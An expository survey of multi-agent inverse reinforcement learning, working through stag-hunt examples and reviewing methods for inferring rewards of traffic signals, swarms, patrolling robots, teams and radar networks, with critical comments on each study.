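# Inferring payoffs from observed behaviour when there are several actors or a hidden goal

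## The problem and the concepts it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. An observer watches an actor make choices, assumes that the choices serve the actor's aims well, and looks for a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action) under which the choices are good ones. The name also covers the methods for solving the problem (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Most of the early work has a single actor and an observer who only watches, but many situations in which we want to infer someone's aims are different.

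*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, 2010) studies how one might recover the rewards behind the behaviour of several actors who serve a joint purpose. Its example is four traffic signals at the crossings of two roads and two avenues, with a highway running past two of the crossings. Each signal gives the green light to one direction at a time. The authority that runs the network cares about traffic over the whole area, and may care more about the crossings next to the highway, but an outsider sees only the lights changing.

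Bidders in an auction have no shared goal. Each has a private valuation of the item, and the auctioneer sees only the bids. A low bid may come from someone who does not much want the item, or from someone who wants it badly but expects little competition. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) lists auctions among the applications of payoff inference, along with pricing and security. It cites Nekipelov and colleagues (2015), who estimate the valuations of advertisers bidding for places beside search results. They assume that each advertiser bids according to a learning rule that leaves it with little regret in the long run.

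A robot might watch a person walk across a kitchen towards some object. If it knew what the person was after, it could fetch the object or open the right cupboard. *NOPA* (2023), a paper on home assistants, describes a problem of this kind, in which the helper sees the state of the whole room but has to infer the person's goal from the steps the person has taken so far. The helper has to start helping before it has seen everything the person will do.

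### One actor

The usual model of decisions taken step by step is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the actor got there. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The value of a policy from state $s$ is the reward the actor can expect to collect by following it,

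$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (Some authors, Natarajan and colleagues among them, use the average reward per step instead.) An optimal policy has the highest value any policy can have, from every state.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for a good policy. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as Ng and Russell defined it in 2000, an observer has measurements of an actor's behaviour over time and must determine the reward function that the actor is optimizing. The observer usually also has a model of the environment, because one cannot tell whether an action was sensible without knowing where it was likely to lead.

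Even with one actor and a perfect model, the problem has no unique answer. If $R(s,a) = 0$ for every state and action, then $V^{\pi}(s) = 0$ for every policy, so every policy is optimal, including whichever one the actor followed.

Ruling out the zero reward by hand is not enough, because a reward of 7 everywhere also makes every behaviour optimal, and any reward function that fits the observed behaviour still fits it after multiplication by a positive number. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell call the existence of a large set of reward functions that make the observed policy optimal "degeneracy", and treat it as a key issue for all their methods. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress that the reward remains unidentifiable even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour, and credit the observation to Russell's original 1998 paper.

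The opposite problem, which matters more with real people, is that once the observer has ruled out trivial reward functions, there may be none left under which the behaviour is exactly optimal. This can happen because people make mistakes, or because the observer's model of their surroundings is only roughly right. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2018) lists both problems at the outset.

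Researchers on the single-actor problem have mostly responded by adding a rule for choosing among rewards. Ng and Russell prefer the reward that separates the observed policy from other policies by the largest margin. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) put a prior probability on each reward function and update it as they observe behaviour, assuming that the actor takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) use the principle of maximum entropy, choosing the distribution over courses of action that matches the observations and assumes as little as possible beyond them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats all of these as variations on one assumption, "demonstration by expert", in which the person acts optimally, perhaps with some noise, as if nobody were watching. In each case, part of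 the answer depends on an assumption that the observer supplies and the behaviour cannot confirm, such as that a driver's true reward is the one with the widest margin.

### Several actors

A normal-form game is the simplest model of several actors. Each player chooses one action without seeing the others' choices, and each receives a payoff that depends on the joint action, that is, on what everybody chose. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the stag hunt as their running example. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch hares alone. With illustrative numbers, and player 1's payoff first in each cell:

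| | Player 2: Stag | Player 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player's strategy may be a single action or a set of probabilities over actions. Write $\mu$ and $\nu$ for the strategies of players 1 and 2, and $J_1(\mu,\nu)$ for player 1's expected payoff. Player 1's regret is what player 1 could have gained by the best change of their own strategy while player 2's stayed as it was:

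$$\text{Reg}_1(\mu,\nu) = \max_{\mu'} J_1(\mu',\nu) - J_1(\mu,\nu).$$

Player 2's regret is defined in the same way. The Nash gap is the larger of the two regrets. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies with a Nash gap of zero, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the gap is at most $\epsilon$, the pair is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) give these definitions in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*.

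In the table, suppose player 1 hunts the stag and player 2 hunts hares. Player 1 gets 0 and could have had 2 by hunting hares too, a regret of 2. Player 2 gets 3 and could have had 4 by joining the stag hunt, a regret of 1. The Nash gap is the larger regret, 2. If both hunt the stag, either would lose 1 by switching alone, so both regrets are zero and the pair is an equilibrium. Both hunting hares is also an equilibrium, since a lone stag hunter gets nothing. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player hunts the stag with probability 2/3. Both actions then have an expected payoff of 8/3, so neither player can gain by changing the probabilities. If both players instead choose by tossing a fair coin, each gets 2.25 on average. Either could get 2.5 by always hunting hares while the other kept tossing, so the Nash gap is 0.25, and coin-tossing is close to an equilibrium under these payoffs but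 isn't one.

A Markov game places such choices in a world that moves between states, as in an MDP, but the probabilities of the next state depend on the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ of all the players. Each player $i$ has a reward function $R^i(s, \mathbf{a})$, where $s$ is the current state. A Markov game with one player is an MDP, and one with a single state and a single round is a normal-form game. A player's regret is now the most they could add to their value by switching to another policy while the others kept theirs. In a Nash equilibrium of a Markov game, no player can increase their value in this way from any state.

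Single-actor IRL can give wrong answers if applied unchanged to a game. Under the payoffs in the table, player 1 hunts hares because player 2 does, and would switch to stag if player 2 did. An observer who sees player 1 hunt hares every day and concludes that player 1 prefers hare to stag is therefore mistaken. An action's value depends on what the other players do, so a player's behaviour is evidence about their payoffs only when combined with the others' behaviour. In this example, the observer has only seen what player 1 does when player 2 hunts hares (the right-hand column). These observations show that player 1 likes (Hare, Hare) at least as much as (Stag, Hare), but they give no information about player 1's payoffs in the left-hand column.

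The single-actor reading would do no harm if player 2 never changed, because a player with fixed habits is just part of player 1's environment, and player 1 faces an ordinary MDP. The reading causes errors when someone uses the inferred payoffs to predict what player 1 will do after player 2 changes strategy. An observer who has filled in the left-hand column so that hare is always the better choice will expect player 1 to keep hunting hares after player 2 turns to the stag, but player 1 will switch to the stag too. Bergerault and colleagues make the general point that a reward can explain behaviour perfectly in one interaction and still fail to predict how the same actor responds to an opponent with a new strategy.

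A further difficulty is that "optimal" has a settled meaning in an MDP but not in a game, where each player's best strategy depends on what the other does. IRL has to assume that the observed behaviour is good in some sense, so the observer must choose a standard of good play. Payoffs rationalize the behaviour if it meets that standard under them. The common choice is Nash equilibrium, which is demanding because each player's strategy has to be a best response to what the others actually do. Waugh and colleagues start from regret instead. They assume that players prefer less regret, but not that they have none, and they allow a shared signal, such as a traffic light, to coordinate the players' choices. The familiar degeneracy remains whichever standard the observer chooses, since, as Barbara and colleagues note, a payoff matrix of zeros is compatible with any equilibrium.

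An observer still needs a standard when the actors share an aim. Suppose that both hunters wanted only their total catch to be large. The total is 8 if both hunt stag, 4 if both hunt hare, and 3 if one hunts stag and the other hare. Hunting stag together is best, but hunting hare together is still an equilibrium, because if either hunter switches alone the total falls from 4 to 3. The condition that nobody can improve matters alone is therefore weaker than the condition that the actors together do as well as possible. An observer who assumes the stronger condition is assuming that something coordinates the actors, as the central controller does in the traffic example.

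The multiplicity of equilibria also makes the usual test of an inferred reward unreliable. All optimal policies of an MDP have the same value, so an observer can test an inferred reward by computing a policy from it and measuring how far that policy falls short of the actor's under the true reward. In the stag hunt, the three equilibria give each player 4, 8/3 and 2. If the observed pair hunted stag and the policies computed from the inferred payoffs have both players hunting hares, the shortfall is half the original payoff, even though neither player is making a mistake given what the other does. Freihaut and Ramponi count this among the fundamental differences between IRL with one actor and IRL with several, so they measure success by the Nash gap of the computed policies in the true game. The Nash gap is zero whenever no player can gain by deviating alone, so it doesn't distinguish the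 good equilibrium from the poor one.

### An observer who also acts

The robot in the kitchen only needs to decide what to do now, which it can do without a complete reward function. In *NOPA*, the helper's expected reward is the probability, given the person's actions so far, that the current state of the room satisfies the person's goal, minus a penalty for the helper's own action. Uncertainty about the goal therefore matters only when it affects how the robot should help. If the cups and the plates are in the same cupboard, the robot can open it without knowing which the person wants.

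Inference is more complicated when a robot is there to help a person than when it only observes them, because the person may take the robot into account. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, someone who makes a cup of coffee efficiently while a robot watches behaves as the demonstration-by-expert assumption requires, but teaches the robot poorly. The person would reveal more about what they want by showing the robot where the spare coffee is, or by explaining what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate too long, even though this is a less efficient way to make coffee.

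How much the robot should learn from an action therefore depends on how the person chooses actions in general. Let $b(\theta)$ be the robot's probability that the person's goal is $\theta$, and $\pi^H(a \mid s, \theta)$ the probability that a person with that goal takes action $a$ in state $s$. After seeing the action, the robot's new probability by Bayes' rule is

$$b^{+}(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi^H(a \mid s, \theta).$$

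Suppose a person is equally likely to be heading for a cup slightly to the left or a book slightly to the right, and steps left. A person who ignores the robot might step left 50% of the time when heading for the cup and 40% of the time when heading for the book, so the step raises the probability of the cup from 50% to about 56%. A person who wants the robot to infer the goal might exaggerate, stepping left 90% of the time for the cup and 10% of the time for the book, and the same step then raises the probability of the cup to 90%. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence of the robot's belief on the person's entire policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games, which are models where the person and the machine pursue the person's objective together but only the person knows what it is. A robot with the wrong idea of how the person behaves will draw the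 wrong conclusion even if it sees the step clearly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who introduced the assistance game under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), compared related lines of work by who knows the reward, whether the observer acts, and how the model treats the person. In their account, the actors in Natarajan and colleagues' paper on traffic signals cooperate and all know the common reward, while the observer is passive. This simplifies the paper slightly, since each signal has its own reward and the common reward is a weighted sum of these. The observer is also passive in the work of Waugh and colleagues and of Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2015), which infers payoffs in general games, where the players need not share an aim.

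The model closest to CIRL in this comparison is the hidden-goal MDP of Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), where a machine helps a person whose goal it cannot see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard it as a special case of their own model, with one difference they consider crucial. Fern and colleagues model the person as part of the environment, with habits the machine can learn to predict, whereas in CIRL the person is a player who chooses with the robot in mind and so has a reason to teach it. The 2016 paper also mentions, but leaves to others, the combined case in which a robot tries to serve a group of people whose objectives may compete. It compares that problem to mechanism design, the part of economics concerned with writing rules under which self-interested choices lead to a good collective result.

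## Several actors with a common aim

Behaviour is easiest to interpret when all the actors want the same thing, since one payoff function then has to account for everything they do. The actors together maximize a common payoff $R(s,\mathbf{a})$, which is a function of the state and the joint action. As the stag hunt showed, joint maximization is a stronger assumption than Nash equilibrium, so it lets an observer conclude more from the same behaviour.

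Suppose two actors have three actions each and choose once. There are nine joint actions, so the common payoff is a table of nine numbers. If the actors chose the best joint action, the number in the observed cell is at least as large as each of the other eight, which gives the observer eight inequalities. If they only played a Nash equilibrium, neither actor could gain by switching alone to either of its two other actions. That gives four inequalities, which compare the observed cell with the others in its row and column. The remaining four cells could hold any numbers, including much larger ones, because the actors could reach them only by changing together. With $n$ actors and $k$ actions each, a best joint action gives $k^n-1$ inequalities and an equilibrium gives $n(k-1)$. For example, one observed setting of four traffic signals with four phases each yields 255 inequalities if it is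 the best joint setting, and 12 if it is only an equilibrium.

The observer learns much less about what each actor wants. Suppose a controller chooses the joint action that maximizes $w_1R_1+w_2R_2$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two actors' rewards and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ express how much each actor matters. Take any function $f$ of the state and the joint action, add $f/w_1$ to $R_1$ and subtract $f/w_2$ from $R_2$:

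$$w_1\left(R_1+\frac{f}{w_1}\right)+w_2\left(R_2-\frac{f}{w_2}\right)=w_1R_1+w_2R_2.$$

The controller's objective is unchanged, so it makes the same choices in every situation, and no amount of observation can show which pair of rewards is right. In the stag hunt, a controller that weights the hunters equally will send both after the stag whether they get 4 each from it or one gets 7 and the other 1. The difference matters once the controller leaves, because a hunter who gets only 1 from the stag would rather hunt hares for 3. Observation can't identify the weights either, because doubling $w_1$ and halving $R_1$ also leaves the objective unchanged.

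Designers of artificial teams call a version of this problem credit assignment. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) gives it as a reason to doubt human ratings of team behaviour, because a rater who sees a team succeed cannot easily isolate one agent's contribution. The paper adds that coordinated demonstrations are hard to collect. Its own method has a language model write candidate reward programs and uses simulations to select among them, without inferring anything from observed behaviour.

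The freedom to shift $f$ between actors disappears if each actor's reward depends only on that actor's own situation and actions. The shift in $R_1$ could then vary only with actor 1's situation and the shift in $R_2$ only with actor 2's, so $f$ would have to be constant. Several of the methods below make this assumption, sometimes for computational reasons, but it does not help identify the weights.

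### The controller and the traffic signals

In the model of Natarajan and colleagues, a central controller that the observer never sees sets all the signals so as to maximize the weighted sum of their rewards, averaged per time step. For signal $i$, write $\theta^i=r^i-\rho^i$ for its reward in each state minus its average reward per step, and let $\theta=\sum_i w_i\theta^i$ be the weighted sum over all the signals. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under joint action $a$, and let $a_1$ stand for the joint action that the controller chose. The values of the states under the observed policy are then $(I-P_{a_1})^{-1}\theta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The controller's choice is optimal if the states it leads to are worth at least as much, on average, as those any other joint action leads to:

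$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-P_{a_1})^{-1}\theta\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every } a\neq a_1.$$

The immediate reward drops out because the derivation gives both actions the same reward in the current state and compares only what follows.

The inverse does not exist as written, because every row of $P_{a_1}$ sums to 1. Natarajan and colleagues therefore use $I-(1-\epsilon)P_{a_1}$ with a small $\epsilon$. They warn against confusing $1-\epsilon$ with a discount factor, since it is not used to choose actions later. In the inference, however, it has the same effect as a discount factor, and the condition becomes the one Ng and Russell derived for a single actor with discounted rewards, with joint actions in place of single ones.

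Many rewards satisfy the condition, as in the single-actor problem. The method picks the $\theta$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{s}\min_{a\neq a_1}\Big[(P_{a_1}(s)-P_a(s))(I-P_{a_1})^{-1}\theta\Big]-\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert,$$

where $P_a(s)$ is the row of $P_a$ for state $s$, subject to the optimality condition and an upper bound on the size of each entry of $\theta$. The sum is the margin by which the observed action beats the second-best one, added up over states. The other term is a penalty on large rewards, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards (the L1 norm) or the largest of them (L∞), the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. With the L2 norm it is a quadratic program. In the traffic experiment L1 left most states with no reward at all, L2 spread moderate rewards over most states, and L∞ separated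 the states sharply. All three started from the same behaviour, so these differences come from the penalty and say nothing about the signals.

If the weights are also unknown, the constraints contain products of unknown weights and unknown rewards, which can make the problem intractable. Natarajan and colleagues give each of the $M$ signals the weight $1/M$ and leave the joint estimation of weights and rewards to future work. They describe the obstacle as computational, since the program is no longer convex. The behaviour itself also does not determine the weights, so a faster solver would not be enough.

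The last simplification has the largest effect. If each signal has its own states and actions, the program splits into $M$ ordinary single-actor IRL problems, one per signal. Each compares the settings of one signal while the others behave as they did in the data, so the neighbours enter only through the estimated transition probabilities, which average over whatever the neighbours were doing when the observer collected the data. In the example with two actors and three actions, the split leaves two inequalities for each actor, four in all. Nash play gives the same number, so the split loses the extra information that a common payoff would have provided.

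A green light at one crossing sends cars to the next, so the crossings are not independent. If they were, treating them separately would lose nothing, because the best joint action would be each signal's best setting, whatever the weights. Natarajan and colleagues point out at the start of their paper that learning each signal's reward separately can go wrong, because what is best for one signal may be bad for another. They still infer the rewards separately, and coordinate the signals only afterwards, with a controller that combines the learned rewards.

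The practical reason was the size of the joint problem. In the simulation, each signal has four settings: north–south, east–west, and two kinds of left turn. A signal's state records whether the traffic waiting for each setting is low, medium or high, so each signal has $3^4=81$ states and the four signals together would have $81^4$, about 43 million. Cars appear at random places with random destinations and take the shortest route. The expert is a hand-written list of rules for each signal. For example, a signal serves the first setting if its traffic is high, otherwise the fourth if that is high, otherwise the first if its traffic is medium. The two signals near the highway give the north–south direction the highest priority. The linear programs used about 15,000 state–action pairs per signal.

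The learner agreed with the expert in more states as the number of examples grew to about 8,000, and in fewer after that. In another test, with 16,000 examples and the L1 penalty, the number of vehicles at the crossings rose steeply over time under the expert and stayed nearly constant under the learner. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the learner can both imitate the expert and improve on it, and they interpret the falling agreement beyond 8,000 examples as a sign of improvement. A learner that was getting worse would also agree less with the expert, so the evidence for improvement has to come from the vehicle counts.

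It isn't obvious how a learner could outperform the expert it learned from. The method looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. If it finds one for the joint behaviour, nobody can collect more of that reward than the expert does. Having fewer vehicles at the crossings is then an improvement by the experimenters' own measure, which the inference never used, and is little evidence of whether the inferred reward is right. Natarajan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the learner's exploration, but exploration can only help a learner find the best policy for a reward, and the expert was assumed to be following that policy already.

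The split offers a better explanation. Each signal's rules only have to be optimal given the other signals' rules, so four such signals can still perform badly together, like two hunters who each hunt hares when they could catch a stag together. A controller that maximizes the sum of the inferred rewards could then score higher than the expert on those same rewards.

Another possible cause is the randomness in the learner's choices. The expert always makes the same choice in the same state, and lets traffic build up at the crossings it isn't favouring. The learner uses a Boltzmann rule, which chooses actions at random but favours those with higher values. In a shorter account of the work, Natarajan and colleagues list the probabilities for five selected states. The learner picked the expert's action with probability between 0.30 and 0.43, compared with 0.25 for choosing uniformly at random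 among four settings. A signal that switched at random would also keep any queue from waiting forever. They report no comparison with such a signal, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the inferred reward.

Natarajan and colleagues describe their problem inconsistently. In the abstract they say that they observe "uncoordinated behavior", but in the introduction they describe agents that coordinate under a central mediator. The introduction is closer to the account by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which all the actors know the common reward. Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*, call the problem non-cooperative, although they too mention the mediator. The general optimality condition fits the coordinated reading, because it requires the joint action to be best for the weighted sum. (If a controller sets the signals,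 it makes no difference whether they have access to that sum.) The programs that produced the results and the data, which came from four separate lists of rules, fit the uncoordinated reading, which is also the one that leaves room for the learner to improve on the expert.

### Actors without a controller

A central mediator does not suit a flock of birds or a school of fish, so Šošić and colleagues instead assume that all the agents are interchangeable. The agents have the same abilities, follow the same policy, and share a reward function $R(o)$, where $o$ is what an agent can observe of its neighbourhood. If the starting positions favour no particular agent, any two agents who make the same observation can expect the same future reward, because swapping two agents' states is equivalent to swapping their names. One value function therefore applies to the whole swarm, and an observer can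 use existing single-actor methods. The observer guesses a reward, computes the policy the swarm would follow under it, compares the resulting behaviour with the recorded behaviour, adjusts the reward, and repeats.

Agents that share a reward function may still receive different payoffs, because each collects the reward for its own observation. Two hunters who both value hares, for example, may compete for the same one. The policy that Šošić and colleagues compute is therefore a symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which each agent responds as well as it can to a swarm that follows the same policy. A different policy might be better for all of them.

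Šošić and colleagues tested the method on the Vicsek model, in which 200 simulated particles move through a square and keep turning towards the average heading of their neighbours, with some random error. The method learned one reward value for each of 36 levels of misalignment. The learned reward was highest for particles in line with their neighbours, and particles that maximized it lined up almost as well as the originals. A reward estimated from a single particle's track and a hand-written reward for near-perfect alignment only both did worse. The three rewards ranked in the same order in a second test, on a grid of 10,000 atoms that each copy the majority of their 24 nearest neighbours. The particles follow a formula and have no true reward, as the researchers point out, so the experiment can only show that the learned reward reproduces the behaviour.

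Šošić and colleagues also show that when actors see less, their behaviour can fit more rewards. An agent that sees the whole swarm must choose the best action in every state of the swarm. An agent that sees only its neighbours must meet a weaker condition, choosing the action that is best on average over all the states that look the same to it. Every reward that explains a behaviour in agents that see the whole swarm therefore also explains it in agents that see only their neighbours, but the reverse need not hold. Šošić and colleagues leave open how well a local reward can reproduce the behaviour of a swarm whose controller sees the whole swarm. *Show me what you want* (2023) applies single-actor methods of this kind to the design of robot swarms from demonstrations.

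The observer's view may be limited too. In *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions*, Bogert and Doshi (2014) consider a robot that watches two others patrol a corridor from inside a room and has to slip past them. It sees only part of their route, and rarely both patrollers at once, so it can't reconstruct their joint behaviour directly. Bogert and Doshi give each patroller its own MDP and its own reward, a weighted sum of features such as "has moved" and "turned around here". They treat the patrollers as independent except where they meet head-on in a narrow corridor and must coordinate to pass. They model this encounter as a small game whose Nash equilibria are the ways of passing, such as one robot stopping while the other sidesteps.

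If the meeting happens out of sight, the observer doesn't know which equilibrium the patrollers chose. It simulates the patrols under each equilibrium $e$, counts how often the patrollers visit each visible state, and gives the equilibrium a weight

$$\omega_e\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_{s\ \text{visible}}\big|\mu^{e}(s)-\hat{\mu}(s)\big|\Big),$$

where $\mu^e$ are the simulated visit frequencies and $\hat\mu$ the observed ones. An encounter that nobody saw thus leaves a trace in when and where the patrollers turn up afterwards. The rewards are those that best match the observed features in the visible states, given the weighted mixture of equilibria.

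In simulations, modelling the encounters made the learned behaviour significantly more accurate in both a small and a large building. Without the game, accuracy fell as the observer saw more of the area, because it saw more encounters and had to explain them as the independent habits of two robots. With a full view, it was no more accurate than with a tenth of the area visible. With the game, an observer that watched for long enough (350 seconds, for example) got past the patrol about as often as one that already knew the patrollers' policies. In tests with real robots in the small building, with about a tenth of the area visible, the observer got past the patrol in up to about 60% of runs.

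These results show that ignoring even brief interactions can make an inference less accurate. Bogert and Doshi set the payoffs of the passing game themselves, choosing them so that the sensible ways of passing would be equilibria, and the observer infers only which equilibrium the patrollers played. The results therefore don't show that the observer can infer the patrollers' payoffs in an encounter.

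Even an observer with a clear view has no data on states that the actors never enter. *MA-UITD* (2026), for example, infers a separate reward for each agent from a fixed set of recordings. For states outside those recordings, its estimates depend largely on the penalty term and the kind of function it fits. The paper advises caution about these estimates until there are more data, and it leaves larger groups to future work.

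### Who is cooperating with whom

All these methods assume that the observer knows who is on the team. In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) study the reverse problem, in which the observer knows what each outcome is worth to each individual and has to infer who is working with whom. With three or more actors, the observer has to infer more than whether people cooperate, since two may cooperate to compete with a third.

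Their model builds teams out of simple parts. The members of a team plan as if one mind controlled them all, maximizing the sum of their rewards, and each then carries out their own part of the plan. An actor outside the team predicts what the others will do, treats them as part of the environment, and responds as well as possible. Nesting these steps gives a large family of possible structures $h$. The observer updates the probability of each from the states $s_t$ and an actor's actions $a_t$:

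$$P(h\mid s_{1:T},a_{1:T})\propto P(h)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid s_t,h),\qquad P(a\mid s,h)\propto e^{\beta Q_h(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q_h(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ to an actor who plans according to $h$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably actors choose the better action.

Shum and colleagues compared the model with 37 people who watched nine short scenes of a stag hunt on a grid. Each scene had three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare was worth 1 point to whoever caught it. Catching a stag took at least two hunters, who shared 20 points. At three moments in each scene, the participants rated how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. The model's ratings were close to theirs, and both often inferred the hunters' intentions from a single move. In one scene, two hunters seemed to be cornering a stag until one turned aside for a hare, after which neither the participants nor the model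 still rated the pair as likely to be cooperating. The participants were generally less confident than the model. In one scene they recognized a team sooner than the model did, but the model's ratings for that scene were closer to theirs when it started with a higher probability of cooperation.

In a second experiment, the model's predictions of the hunters' next moves correlated with people's predictions at above 0.7. A model in which hunters only respond to one another, and never plan jointly, did worse. Both experiments measure agreement with human judgement. Hunters on the same team also walk towards the same spot in these scenes, so a simple rule of thumb about who is converging might do well too. Shum and colleagues propose scenes with doors and obstacles to rule this out, and note that the computation scales badly with the number of actors. Knowing the payoffs also helps the observer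 a great deal. If the observer had to infer them too, some cases would be impossible to settle, because cooperation and conflict can produce identical play.

A stricter approach tests whether the behaviour is consistent with teamwork at all. It comes from economics, where Afriat showed in 1967 how to check whether any utility function could explain a list of purchases at different prices. If a shopper buys apples when pears are cheaper, and pears when apples are cheaper, no stable preference can explain both purchases. Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler (2022), in *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network*, apply a group version of this test to radars tracking a target. The target's manoeuvres correspond to prices, the radars' signal power to purchases, and their total power to the budget. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*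 (2025) stresses that most multi-agent IRL assumes coordination instead of testing for it. It also covers a similar test for Nash play in a restricted class of games.

Coordination here means Pareto efficiency: no actor could be better off without another being worse off. If the utilities are concave (each further unit of power adds no more than the one before), every efficient outcome maximizes some weighted sum of them, so this is the controller's problem again. Let $\alpha_t$ be the prices at observation $t$ and $\beta_t^i$ what actor $i$ then chose. The behaviour passes if there are positive numbers $u_t^i$ and $\lambda_t^i$ such that

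$$u_s^i-u_t^i\ \le\ \lambda_t^i\,\alpha_t^{\top}(\beta_s^i-\beta_t^i)\qquad\text{for all } s,t \text{ and } i.$$

Here $u_t^i$ is the actor's utility at observation $t$, and $\lambda_t^i$ is the rate at which a larger budget would have increased it. If the observer can't see exactly how much power each radar used, the test also searches for a way of dividing the total power among them that passes. The test accepted data from three simulated radars that coordinated, and it rejected 95 of 100 data sets in which the radars' outputs were random.

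Random output is easy to distinguish from coordination, however. No inequality in the list involves two different actors, so if each radar had its own fixed power budget and used it as well as it could, without regard for the others, every inequality would hold and the test would report coordination. The test detects only that each actor behaves consistently, which is also true of purposeful actors who are unaware of one another. The definition of coordination in the 2022 paper makes this possible by allowing the actors' weights to change from one observation to the next. Fixed weights and a single shared budget would link the actors, because the $\lambda_t^i$ would then have to rise and fall together. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, write the weights as fixed but keep the same separate inequalities. They say the test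 can distinguish drones that coordinate from drones with independent policies, but their simulation again uses random behaviour for the uncoordinated case. *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (2025) also applies the group test to drones.

The 2025 paper's more useful advance is its treatment of noise. Measurement error alone can make coordinated behaviour fail the inequalities, so Snow and Krishnamurthy compute how much the inequalities would have to be relaxed to fit the data, and compare that with what noise would produce. The observer can set an upper limit on the chance of wrongly rejecting coordination. To estimate utilities, they choose those that perform best on the worst-case data set close to the observed one. In simulations with three actors, this reduced the average error by about 15% and the worst-case error by about 11%. They measure error by how well the utilities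 predict the group's efficient choices, which is sensible when many utilities lead to the same choices.

They also suggest estimating the weights from the group's response to new prices, to find out which members have priority or lead the group. The inequalities still hold if all of one actor's $u_t^i$ and $\lambda_t^i$ are doubled, but this halves that actor's estimated weight. To learn who leads the group, an observer would therefore need another way to compare members' utilities.

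## Payoffs that make observed play an equilibrium

Players in most games have their own aims, so an observer has to infer a separate payoff function for each player. An inverse game specifies the players, their available actions and their observed strategies, but not their payoffs. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) defines a solution as payoff functions that make the observed strategies a Nash equilibrium.

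Suppose there are two players, one choosing a row of a table and the other a column. Let $A_{ij}$ be the row player's payoff when row $i$ meets column $j$, and let $x_i$ and $y_j$ be the observed probabilities of each row and column. Against this column player, row $i$ earns $\sum_j A_{ij}y_j$ on average. The row player is playing an equilibrium strategy if there is a number $v$ such that

$$\sum_j A_{ij}y_j = v \quad\text{if } x_i>0,\qquad\qquad \sum_j A_{ij}y_j\le v\quad\text{if } x_i=0.$$

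Every row the row player uses must give the same expected payoff, because the player would do better by dropping a row that gave less. No unused row may give more. The column player's payoffs must meet similar conditions, with the row probabilities in place of the column probabilities. Since the observer knows the probabilities, these conditions are linear in the unknown payoffs. Finding an equilibrium from known payoffs is harder, because we don't know in advance which rows and columns the players will use.

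### What a mixed strategy reveals

Suppose the row player's payoffs are $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, and the observer sees the row player use both rows while the column player goes left two thirds of the time. Top then earns $(2a+b)/3$ on average and bottom earns $(2c+d)/3$. These must be equal, so

$$2a+b=2c+d.$$

The stag hunt from earlier satisfies this equation, since $2\cdot4+0$ and $2\cdot3+2$ are both 8.

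As long as the row player used both rows, the equation doesn't depend on how often they chose top. It is the same at 55% and at 95%. The row player's frequencies instead constrain the column player's payoffs. Let the column player get $e$ from left and $f$ from right when the row player chooses top, and $g$ from left and $h$ from right when the row player chooses bottom. If the row player chooses top 95% of the time and the column player uses both columns, then $19e+g=19f+h$.

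A player mixes only when indifferent between the actions, and the opponent's frequencies create that indifference. One player's mixing is therefore evidence about the other player's payoffs. In an equilibrium, someone who chooses top 95% of the time doesn't necessarily prefer top, though that would be the natural conclusion about a single actor.

An action that a player chooses even once in a thousand rounds gives an equation, while an action that the player never chooses gives only an inequality. Barbara and colleagues point out that a tiny change in behaviour can therefore greatly change the set of payoffs that fit it.

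These conditions also apply only when the players choose independently. Suppose two hunters both hunt stag on dry days and hares on wet days, and half the days are dry. Each hunts stag half the time, so an observer who overlooked the weather would conclude that $a+b=c+d$. The true payoffs don't satisfy this equation, because $4+0$ is not $3+2$.

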